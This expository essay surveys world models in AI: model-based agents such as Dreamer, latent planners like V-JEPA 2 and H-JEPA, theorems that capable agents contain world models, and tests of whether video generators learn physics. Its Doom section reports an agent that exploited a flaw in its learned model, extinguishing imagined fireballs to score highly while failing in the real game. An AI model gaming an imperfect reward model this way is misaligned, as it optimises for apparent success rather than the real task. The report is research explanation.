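4. Starting from a stored z, the agent picks an action, treats the predictor's output as its new situation, picks another action, and so on.
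5. The agent adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns a situation into an action, so that the predicted rewards go up. Then it returns to step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 happen only inside the world model, so a robot can break imagined vases without breaking real ones. Researchers know that such an agent simulates, because they built it to, but with people they have to infer this from response times and eye movements.

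### A Doom player that cheated in its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made the idea popular in deep learning. One of its agents plays a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded thousands of games with random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into a short code, z. A second network, which has a memory h, learned to predict

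p(z′, dead′ | z, a, h),

the probabilities of the next code and of the player dying, given the current code, the action a and the memory. The controller, which chooses the moves, had only about a thousand adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search tuned these by trying many slightly different controllers and moving towards the ones that survived longest. All of this tuning took place inside the model.

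At first the agent did extremely well in the model and very badly in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, describes how the agent had learned to move in a way that put out incoming fireballs in the model. Its whole strategy relied on a flaw in the model, because fireballs in the real game don't go out this way.

Any search through an imperfect model tends to favor controllers that the model overestimates. Suppose that a hundred controllers would each survive for 500 steps, and that the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 100 steps. The best-looking controller will appear to survive for about 750 steps, because the search selects the one whose survival time the model overestimates most. Searching through more controllers makes this overestimate larger.

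Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. The second network predicts a spread of possible next codes, and a setting called the temperature widens or narrows that spread before the model draws a code from it.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
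| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

A player moving at random survives about 210 steps, so the agent from the least random model was no better than chance. The level counts as solved at an average of 750 steps. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, emphasises that the best agent did better in the real game than in its harder, noisier model. The randomness made it unreliable to use tricks that depend on one exact sequence of predictions, so the search favoured moves that work across many possible futures, even though the model was no more accurate. If the model is too random, however, the agent cannot learn much from it.

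### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the best-known family of agents that learn in this way, called Dreamer. Dreamer limits the damage from model errors by imagining only short sequences, typically 15 steps, each starting from a situation it has really been in. If a prediction had a 2 per cent chance of going badly wrong at each step, about 74 per cent of 15-step sequences would contain no such error, compared with about one in 24,000 sequences of 500 steps. Fifteen steps are too few to show whether most plans succeed, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the reward still to come. The value of an imagined sequence is roughly

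r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v(z₁₅),

where each r is a predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dreamer also keeps playing and retraining its model. If the policy exploits an error, the next round of real play produces data that contradict the model at exactly that point.

The third version appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which Hafner, Pasukonis and others released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, whereas engineers normally have to retune a learning method for each new kind of task. It did better overall than PPO, a widely used model-free method.

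Dreamer was also the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, and find and smelt iron before digging for diamonds. Dreamer received a reward for each of 12 items along the way. Some of the model-free agents it was compared with got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The researchers made blocks break faster than normal, which helps an agent that often changes its action at random. Dreamer also trained for 100 million steps, or about two months of continuous play, while a skilled person needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Learning a model therefore made the agent much better than the model-free agents, but it was still far from the human efficiency that Lake and colleagues admire.

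Dreamer 4 (2025) learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and improved its policy entirely inside that model, without playing Minecraft during training. It still found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. Training without playing is a harder test of the model, because the agent cannot discover where its model is wrong.

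### Planning towards a picture

An agent can also use its world model to search for good actions when it needs them, without practising first, as EMPA does with its learned rules. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which did little better than chance on the harder test of impossible events, controls robots this way. According to i-SCOOP's *ami labs is betting on world models*, the model has 1.2 billion parameters and first trained on more than a million hours of video with no record of actions. Its predictor then learned the effects of a robot's actions from only 62 hours of robot data.

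The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. The planner encodes this picture as z_goal and looks for the actions that minimise

‖ẑ − z_goal‖,

the distance between the predicted latent representation ẑ and the goal's. It tries many candidate actions in the model, concentrates on the ones that come closest, carries out the best, looks again and replans. No reward is involved, so the same model can serve any goal that someone can photograph. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives the planning time as about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pictures. That is a large saving, but 16 seconds would still be far too slow for catching a ball.

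Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere, but for these tasks people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. French Tech Journal's *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a real robot given only the final picture never succeeded. The planner measures progress by distance from the final picture, in which the hand is next to the plate, so going to fetch the cup first counts as moving away from the goal. The planner needs another signal that this move is progress.

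### Planning at several timescales

The same researchers added a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps, and used its predictions in place of the missing pictures. The robot then succeeded 70 per cent of the time. In October 2026, AMI Labs, the company chaired by Yann LeCun, released a more thorough version with several universities. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained up to four levels together, each with its own latent representation and predicting twice as far ahead as the level below.

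In *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, one prediction covers 5 steps of the environment at the lowest level and 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. Planning starts at the top level, which searches for a sequence of large steps that ends near the goal. The state it predicts after the first large step becomes the goal for the level below, which looks for two smaller steps that reach it. This repeats down to the lowest level, which produces real movements. The agent carries out ten steps and then plans again.

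In one test, a four-legged robot called the "ant" had to find its way through a simulated maze to a place shown in a picture.

| Planner | Success in the maze |
|---|---|
| One level | 18% |
| Two levels | 39% |
| Three levels | 73% |
| Four levels | 63% |

Two changes contribute to this improvement. Large steps shorten the search, since a route of 100 steps takes 20 predictions at the lowest level but only 5 at the third. The higher levels also measure distance better. Zhang and colleagues found that at the lowest level, all distant places in the maze looked about equally far from the goal, so the planner had nothing to guide it until it was close. At higher levels, the distance shrank steadily along the corridors. Using a higher level only to measure distance, while still planning with small steps, raised success to at most 31 per cent. Planning with large steps in one shared latent representation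 succeeded about half as often as the full three-level system.

The higher levels measure distance better because they discard detail. The ant's legs swing back and forth many times while its body crosses the maze, and nobody can predict a leg's position far in advance. Training rewards a level for keeping only what it can predict, so the higher levels kept the ant's position and lost the pose of its legs. This resembles Balaban and Ullman's coarse bodies, except that the network learned the simplification itself and applied it to time as well as shape. This happened only where some things change much faster than others. When a robot arm pushed a block or lifted a cube, the higher levels discarded little, and measuring distance at those levels gave no clear benefit.

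The same pressure to keep whatever is predictable can also ruin a model. When Zhang and colleagues trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms, the network represented the room, which never changes during a clip, and left out the robot. Plans based on it were useless. They fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two successive states, which requires representing the robot. Planning at two levels then worked better than planning at one on the real-robot videos. But these tests only compared the arm's planned path with the path a human operator had chosen, and Zhang and colleagues say the next step is to control a physical robot.

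Searching at every level also takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* reports that each level starts from 25 to 800 random sequences of actions and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. With 100 sequences and 50 rounds, for example, the planner would evaluate 5,000 plans per level every time it replans. *WARP-JEPA* replaces this search with a network that proposes several plans at once, keeps them close to behaviour in the training data, and picks the best. Staying close to that behaviour should also make it harder for the planner to exploit errors in the model, since a model is least reliable about actions missing from its training data.

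### Whether capable agents need a model

All of these agents have world models because their designers gave them one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a world model, because the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know whether the door is open can look. Since then, engineers have trained model-free agents that handle a wide range of tasks, which seems to support him.

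But an agent may learn a model that nobody built in. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network used an internal representation of the board. However, a representation of the current board is less than a model of how the board will change. The result also doesn't show that every capable agent must have a world model, a question that two theorems from Google DeepMind address.

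### Staying competent when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision from what it observes, such as a doctor who judges how ill a patient is. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but does not let it retrain. For example, the doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with various side effects. They prove that if the agent still decides well after every change in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome.

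The theorem assumes that the changes include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent can't observe, and random mixtures of these interventions. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as in forecasting or diagnosis, and that at least some changes alter the best decision. Under these assumptions, the result holds for almost all environments, except those whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly.

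The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent wins a point for correctly betting on whether a dropped glass will break, and that glasses break 80 per cent of the time on a stone floor. An experimenter tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has laid a stone floor, and that otherwise someone will catch the glass. The probability of a break is 0.8q, so a perfect agent switches its bet to "break" when this exceeds 0.5, at q = 0.625. From the switching point, the experimenter can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 without dropping a glass. If the same procedure, with suitable mixtures of interventions, gives a different probability for carpet, the agent's bets also reveal that the floor affects whether the glass breaks.

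Real agents are imperfect, and Richens and Everitt measure this by an agent's *regret* δ, the most its expected score can fall short of the best possible. With δ = 0.05, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimate would lie between 0.76 and 0.84. With δ = 0.1, it would lie between 0.73 and 0.89, a range about twice as wide. The theorem shows that errors generally grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered model can also omit weak causal links.

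Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for making good decisions after such changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes the agent is told what has changed, whereas people often have to notice for themselves. Richens and Everitt argue that coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge.

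The theorem's assumption that the agent is competent after *every* change remains hard to meet, and no doctor or machine comes close. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish how much less complete the model would be.

### Reaching many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must choose its actions without randomness, and its probability of achieving each goal must be at least (1 −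 δ) times that of the best possible agent.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is again to watch where a bet switches. Suppose a robot's grasp of a mug succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The robot can reach its goal by pressing a left button and then succeeding at most k times in ten attempts, or by pressing a right button and then succeeding more than k times in ten. It can't try for both, so its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The experimenter raises k from 0 and offers the choice again each time.

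| k | Chance of at most k successes in ten | Chance of more than k | Button a perfect robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. Any success probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make it switch at the same point. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to 0.694 to 0.704. An imperfect robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

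The general bound is looser than this example. Each attempt counts as two subgoals and the button as one, so ten attempts make n = 21. The bound then allows an error of 0.145 even for a perfect robot, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take 2,100 attempts. The bound is also weak for rare events. If the grasp succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, 100 attempts would allow an error about as large as the probability itself, and the robot could treat success as impossible.

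Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the theorem also holds for agents whose choices are partly random, provided δ is below one half. The limit makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would always get at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also finds simpler bets that work better. A robot whose grasp succeeds 70 per cent of the time should bet on three successes in a row (34 per cent) rather than a single failure (30 per cent), but on a single failure rather than four successes in a row (24 per cent). Those two choices place its success rate p between 0.68 and 0.72.

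The theorem extends to agents that can't see everything, even a blind robot, because the goals concern the true state of the world. The robot can reach these goals by moving at random for long enough, so its only real decision is which button to press first. It can succeed without ever detecting that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a blind robot would need no model.

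The weakest point in applying the theorem to real agents is its choice of goals, which are bets about how often an action will succeed. It isn't surprising that an agent has to know the odds to bet well. A robot that is excellent at picking up mugs might be very bad at predicting whether it will succeed at most seven times or more than seven. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets probably work as well. Until someone proves the result for ordinary goals such as tidying a kitchen, it applies to a more unusual kind of competence than the word "general" suggests.

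Their experiment also does not show that model-free agents have world models, because every agent planned with a model that it had learned explicitly. It does show that one can extract a model from an agent's choices alone. They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the environment's probabilities even though the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the assumptions. For the best-trained agents, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals became longer.

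### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem determines what form the model takes. The mug robot could meet the assumptions with a huge table that lists the right button for every k. An observer could calculate 0.7 from the table, but the robot would not need to store that number. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's choices contain the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

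So the theorems don't show that agents simulate events step by step either. A robot could count how often its past grasps succeeded and put the result into the formula for ten attempts, without representing a hand closing on a mug. A formula also fits the students' catches from the cut pendulum, so those catches leave open whether the students used simulation. The theorems support the claim that capable agents have internal models, but they neither support nor weaken the idea that those models work like a video game.

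The 2025 theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose one button opens a door 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. An agent that only has to open the door with its next action needs to know only which button is better, and would behave the same way if the figures were 20 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. An agent needs a model only when it has to weigh several steps against each other.

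The agents in the two theorems also need different kinds of model. If the state of the environment records both the falling glass and the crash at each moment, an agent can reach any goal there by knowing how each action changes the two together, without knowing which causes which. This knowledge is insufficient only when someone changes the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one.

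The theorems can support opposite design choices. Richens and colleagues argue that since a general agent can't avoid learning a model, designers may as well build one in and benefit from inspecting it and planning with it. Sutton could instead conclude that designers can leave the model to training, since training for enough goals produces one anyway. The better choice depends on cost and on how much anyone needs to see inside the agent, and the theorems don't determine either.

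*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent in a world much larger than itself cannot be competent at everything, and so needs an accurate model only of the changes that matter to what it does well. People seem to be like this. They can place a bucket under a falling ball, but a gyroscope baffles them even while they watch it.

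## Video generators and the laws of motion

The theorems about world models apply to agents that pursue goals, so they do not cover video generators, which have no goals and take no actions. Video generators learn from recordings, and some now make clips that people struggle to tell from real ones. They might learn a causal model of how things move, or only what videos usually look like.

### Learning to predict video

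Many generators are *diffusion models*. In training, engineers compress a real clip into a latent representation V and mix it with random noise ε:

noisy clip = √γ × V + √(1 − γ) × ε,

where γ falls from 1 (the clean clip) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy clip, often with a text description or the opening frames, and learns to separate the clip from the noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Halfway through, it has a blurry version of every moment in the clip, not a sharp picture of a glass halfway to the floor. The steps therefore don't correspond to successive states of the world, as they would in a simulation. Other generators, such as Google's VideoPoet, produce video in order of time. Engineers call these "causal" models, but the word refers only to the order and not to causes in the scene.

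Accurate prediction seems to require physics. Suppose a clip shows a falling ball, with Δ seconds between frames. Ignoring air resistance, its height in the next frame follows from the last two:

next height = 2 × current height − previous height − gΔ²,

where g is the strength of gravity. This one rule covers every starting height and speed. But a network could also do well by continuing each clip as the most similar training example continued. If it had trained on rolling balls at every tenth of a metre per second from 1 to 4, the nearest example would never be more than 0.05 out for a ball in that range. For a ball rolling at 6 metres per second, it would be 2 out. Good predictions in familiar scenes can't show which method a network uses, so researchers have to test it on unfamiliar ones.

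Researchers also disagree about whether watching videos is enough to learn physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both positions. Optimists point out that language models learned grammar just by predicting text. Sceptics reply that a system that only watches can't try things out, as a child does with toys, so it can't easily separate causes from correlations. Videos do show many people pushing, dropping and breaking things, which is a little like watching someone else's experiments. Adults who watched someone else's tests of a blicket machine learned less than those who ran their own, but they still learned something.

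### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In 2024, researchers tested this on networks they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. The videos showed simple coloured shapes obeying one or two laws, for example in scenes of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. Each network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

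For balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range, the largest network tested on all three laws had an average error of 0.012 on constant motion after training on 3 million videos. This was almost as good as possible, since measuring the speeds in perfect videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same network's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce errors outside the range. A medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

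The networks seem to make these mistakes because they match new cases to training examples. When the researchers trained a network only on slow balls (speeds 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then tested it on speeds in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training set. This breaks the law of inertia, the simplest law in the experiment. Another network, trained on fast balls rolling in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round. A third, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square, and it made this kind of mistake in all 1,400 tests.

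The networks were much better at combining things they had seen separately. In a harder set of videos, each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding with a red ball, which gives 70 combinations. Ten of these never appeared in training. After the largest network trained on six of the other combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its videos of the ten new ones physically wrong. After it trained on all 60, with ten times as many videos, they judged 10 per cent wrong.

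These networks were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and were trained only on videos of a small two-dimensional world. A commercial generator's training videos include balls moving at nearly every ordinary speed, so it rarely has to predict motion at speeds outside its training range. The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law, but it is not good evidence that larger generators with more varied training do the same.

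### Filmed experiments with real endings

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a test for generators trained on real video. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice from each of three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or just the last frame of those three seconds, and produces the next five seconds. A program then compares the generated video with the filmed one, mostly by checking where and when things move.

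One of its measures divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where at least one does. If the moving areas in the two videos are the same size and half of each overlaps the other, the result is one third. Two takes of the same real experiment averaged 0.678 rather than 1 because no one can repeat a splash exactly. The best generator averaged 0.204. The final score combines four such measures and sets the match between two real takes at 100.

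The researchers also tested how realistic the videos looked by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one and asking which was generated. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 (one frame) | 22.8 | 74.8% |
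| Sora (one frame) | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones but had the lowest physics score of the eight generators. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics, but with only eight generators, the correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Individual videos show more clearly that a generator can produce realistic images and still get the physics wrong. Given a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 made a video in which every frame looked good, but a candle appeared out of nowhere and the match lit it. Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green. This resembles the case of the blue ball that became a square.

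Sora also often cut to another camera angle when told not to, and the scoring treats this as movement in the wrong place, so Sora's score partly measures how well it follows instructions. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found wider problems with the test. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the description didn't say how fast it was rolling or whether it would reach the duck. A single frame can't show speed, so someone with a perfect understanding of physics could have predicted the wrong outcome.

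Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults and retested six newer generators. Better descriptions helped five of the six. They helped Sora 2 most, because its camera moved less. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and much of its earlier lead seems to have come from the irrelevant movement. Small differences between generators on the original test therefore mean little, but the corrections don't account for the 2025 generators' failures with the candle and the green table.

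### Generators in 2026

Newer generators still do worse on physics than on appearance. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each text prompt into questions about the objects, the actions and the physics, and uses them to check the video. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects and 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *RISE-Video* (2026) tests whether generators follow rules that the prompt does not state. Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 2.3 scored about 92 per cent for visual quality and 71 to 79 per cent for physical plausibility, but 21 to 23 per cent on a much stricter measure of overall accuracy.

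Some of these numbers are less certain because they come from automatic judges. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, its physics scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) used three models that interpret pictures to choose the most plausible of two, four or eight generated videos. Having more videos to choose from did not consistently improve the physics, so these judges seem to miss many physical errors.

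*GEOPHYS* (2026) generated up to 16 continuations of each Physics-IQ clip and kept the one that scored best on an automatic measure of plausibility, which raised the Physics-IQ scores. One of the rival measures was the prediction error of V-JEPA 2, the kind of surprise that researchers use to test video networks on impossible events. Generators can therefore often produce a more accurate continuation than their first. This suggests that they have learned something about physics, but a generator that had learned a law exactly would rarely need 16 attempts.

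A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, concludes that video generators capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, without enforcing physical laws.

### Worlds that respond

An interactive video generator can show what would happen if the viewer pushed a glass, but an ordinary one can't. Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate a scene that changes as a user moves through it. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer write that users can also change the scene by typing, and they present this as a way to model counterfactuals. In Pearl's terms, though, changing a scene while it runs is an intervention. To answer a counterfactual question, the system would have to return to an earlier moment and rerun the same scene with one thing changed.

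Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and credited it with "advanced physics" (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It opened the model to some subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Users can make objects collide, change the weather or add a character while the scene runs. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a session lasts about a minute, and objects can change or disappear, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around. Even young infants, by contrast, seem to expect hidden objects to persist.

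The page gives no physics scores, and good ones would be hard to interpret because Gemini models process the user's requests and plan what happens next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem for any generator that takes text. If an apple falls, the generator may have learned how apples move, or it may be following a prompt that includes the fall. In one robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If a caption described a gripper lifting a cup, the video might well show the cup rising even if the real gripper would drop it. A fairer test would describe only the push or the grip and leave the result to the generator.

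### Planets without gravity

Astronomers could predict orbits before they understood them. Johannes Kepler described planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of the planets and their sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

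The researchers didn't look inside the network for Newton's law. They tested whether it used the law when learning something new. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, is easier to see in a smaller example from the same work, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1:

1. A network learns to predict the next move from long lists of moves (right, left or stay).
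2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. They retrain the network on a few lists of moves, each with the label of the position where the walker ends up.
4. They check its answers for other lists, and repeat this with many different labellings.

Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that tracks position should always give the two lists the same label. It should also often give different labels to lists that end at different positions. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 for treating lists that end at the same position alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Yet all its top predictions were legal moves.

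For the planets, the new task was to predict the force on each one, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's forces were poor, even after retraining on 1 per cent of the true values for our own solar system. The researchers then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. In five different samples, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and speeds led the same program to Newton's law every time.

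That comparison is partly unfair, because the positions reveal almost nothing about the planet's mass. The force is proportional to that mass, and by Newton's second law the acceleration is the force divided by the same mass. The mass therefore cancels out, and a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit. But the positions do reveal the distance, and three of the five formulas didn't contain it.

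Nothing in the training rewarded learning the force law, since ellipses are enough to predict orbits. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, which derives a causal model from competence in many changed environments, because the network had only one kind of task. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they retrained networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Kenneth Li and others had shown that a network trained on Othello moves can represent the board, but these results suggest that such networks may keep only as much of it as their original task requires.

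### Drawing the moments in between

If a generator predicts short stretches well and long ones badly, dividing a long prediction into short ones should help. Wang and colleagues applied this idea in *Chain-of-Time* by having image generators draw the moments between the last frame they were given and the one they had to predict. Each drawing served as input for the next, much as people may hold an imagined scene in memory while they move it forward. Unlike the steps of a diffusion model, these pictures represent successive moments.

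The test covered nine kinds of scene, including simulated fluids, pulleys, and real videos of pendulums and bouncing balls. Wang and colleagues tracked the objects in the drawings and found that in some scenes the objects moved roughly as gravity or a swinging motion requires. In the scenes with the most complicated motion, the error grew slightly with each drawing. A generator that only continued every movement in a straight line would predict the same final position in one large step or four smaller ones. Smaller steps helped, which suggests that these generators capture something about how movement changes. But the image generators build on language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, that may have learned the formulas for falling and swinging, so the drawings could either simulate the motion or illustrate a calculation.

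### The same mistakes in people

People are also drawn towards what they know. The less certain students playing Pong were, the nearer they moved the paddle to the middle of the screen, much as the networks of 2024 moved balls towards familiar speeds. Students who could catch a ball from a cut pendulum could not draw its path. Similarly, the orbit network failed to use its predictions for a new task. So neither failing outside familiar conditions nor failing to apply a skill to a different task distinguishes generators from people.

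Low scores on Physics-IQ don't show that generators predict worse than people. The benchmark compares generators with a second take of the same experiment, not with people, and a person asked to draw five seconds of video would do terribly. Even the noisy physics engine that matches people's judgments about towers would often put blocks in the wrong place on any single run, because it gets its answers by averaging several runs.

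People still differ from these models in some ways. People misjudge where a ball will go, but they don't expect it to become a square, and even six-month-olds react when someone secretly swaps one object for another. People can also use new information without retraining. When colour showed which blocks in a tower were heavy, their predictions changed to match, whereas the orbit network still predicted forces wrongly after receiving examples of them. This comparison favours people, though, because heavy blocks are familiar and gravitational forces between planets are not.

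People can also imagine a scene with one object removed, which most video generators never learn to do. This may be due more to their training than to a limit on what they can learn, since one generator improved greatly at it after training on pairs of scenes with and without an object. A fair comparison would show people and a generator the same opening seconds of a new scene. People would point to where they expect a ball to land, and researchers would check where it lands in the generator's video. They would then repeat the test with another ball removed from the scene.
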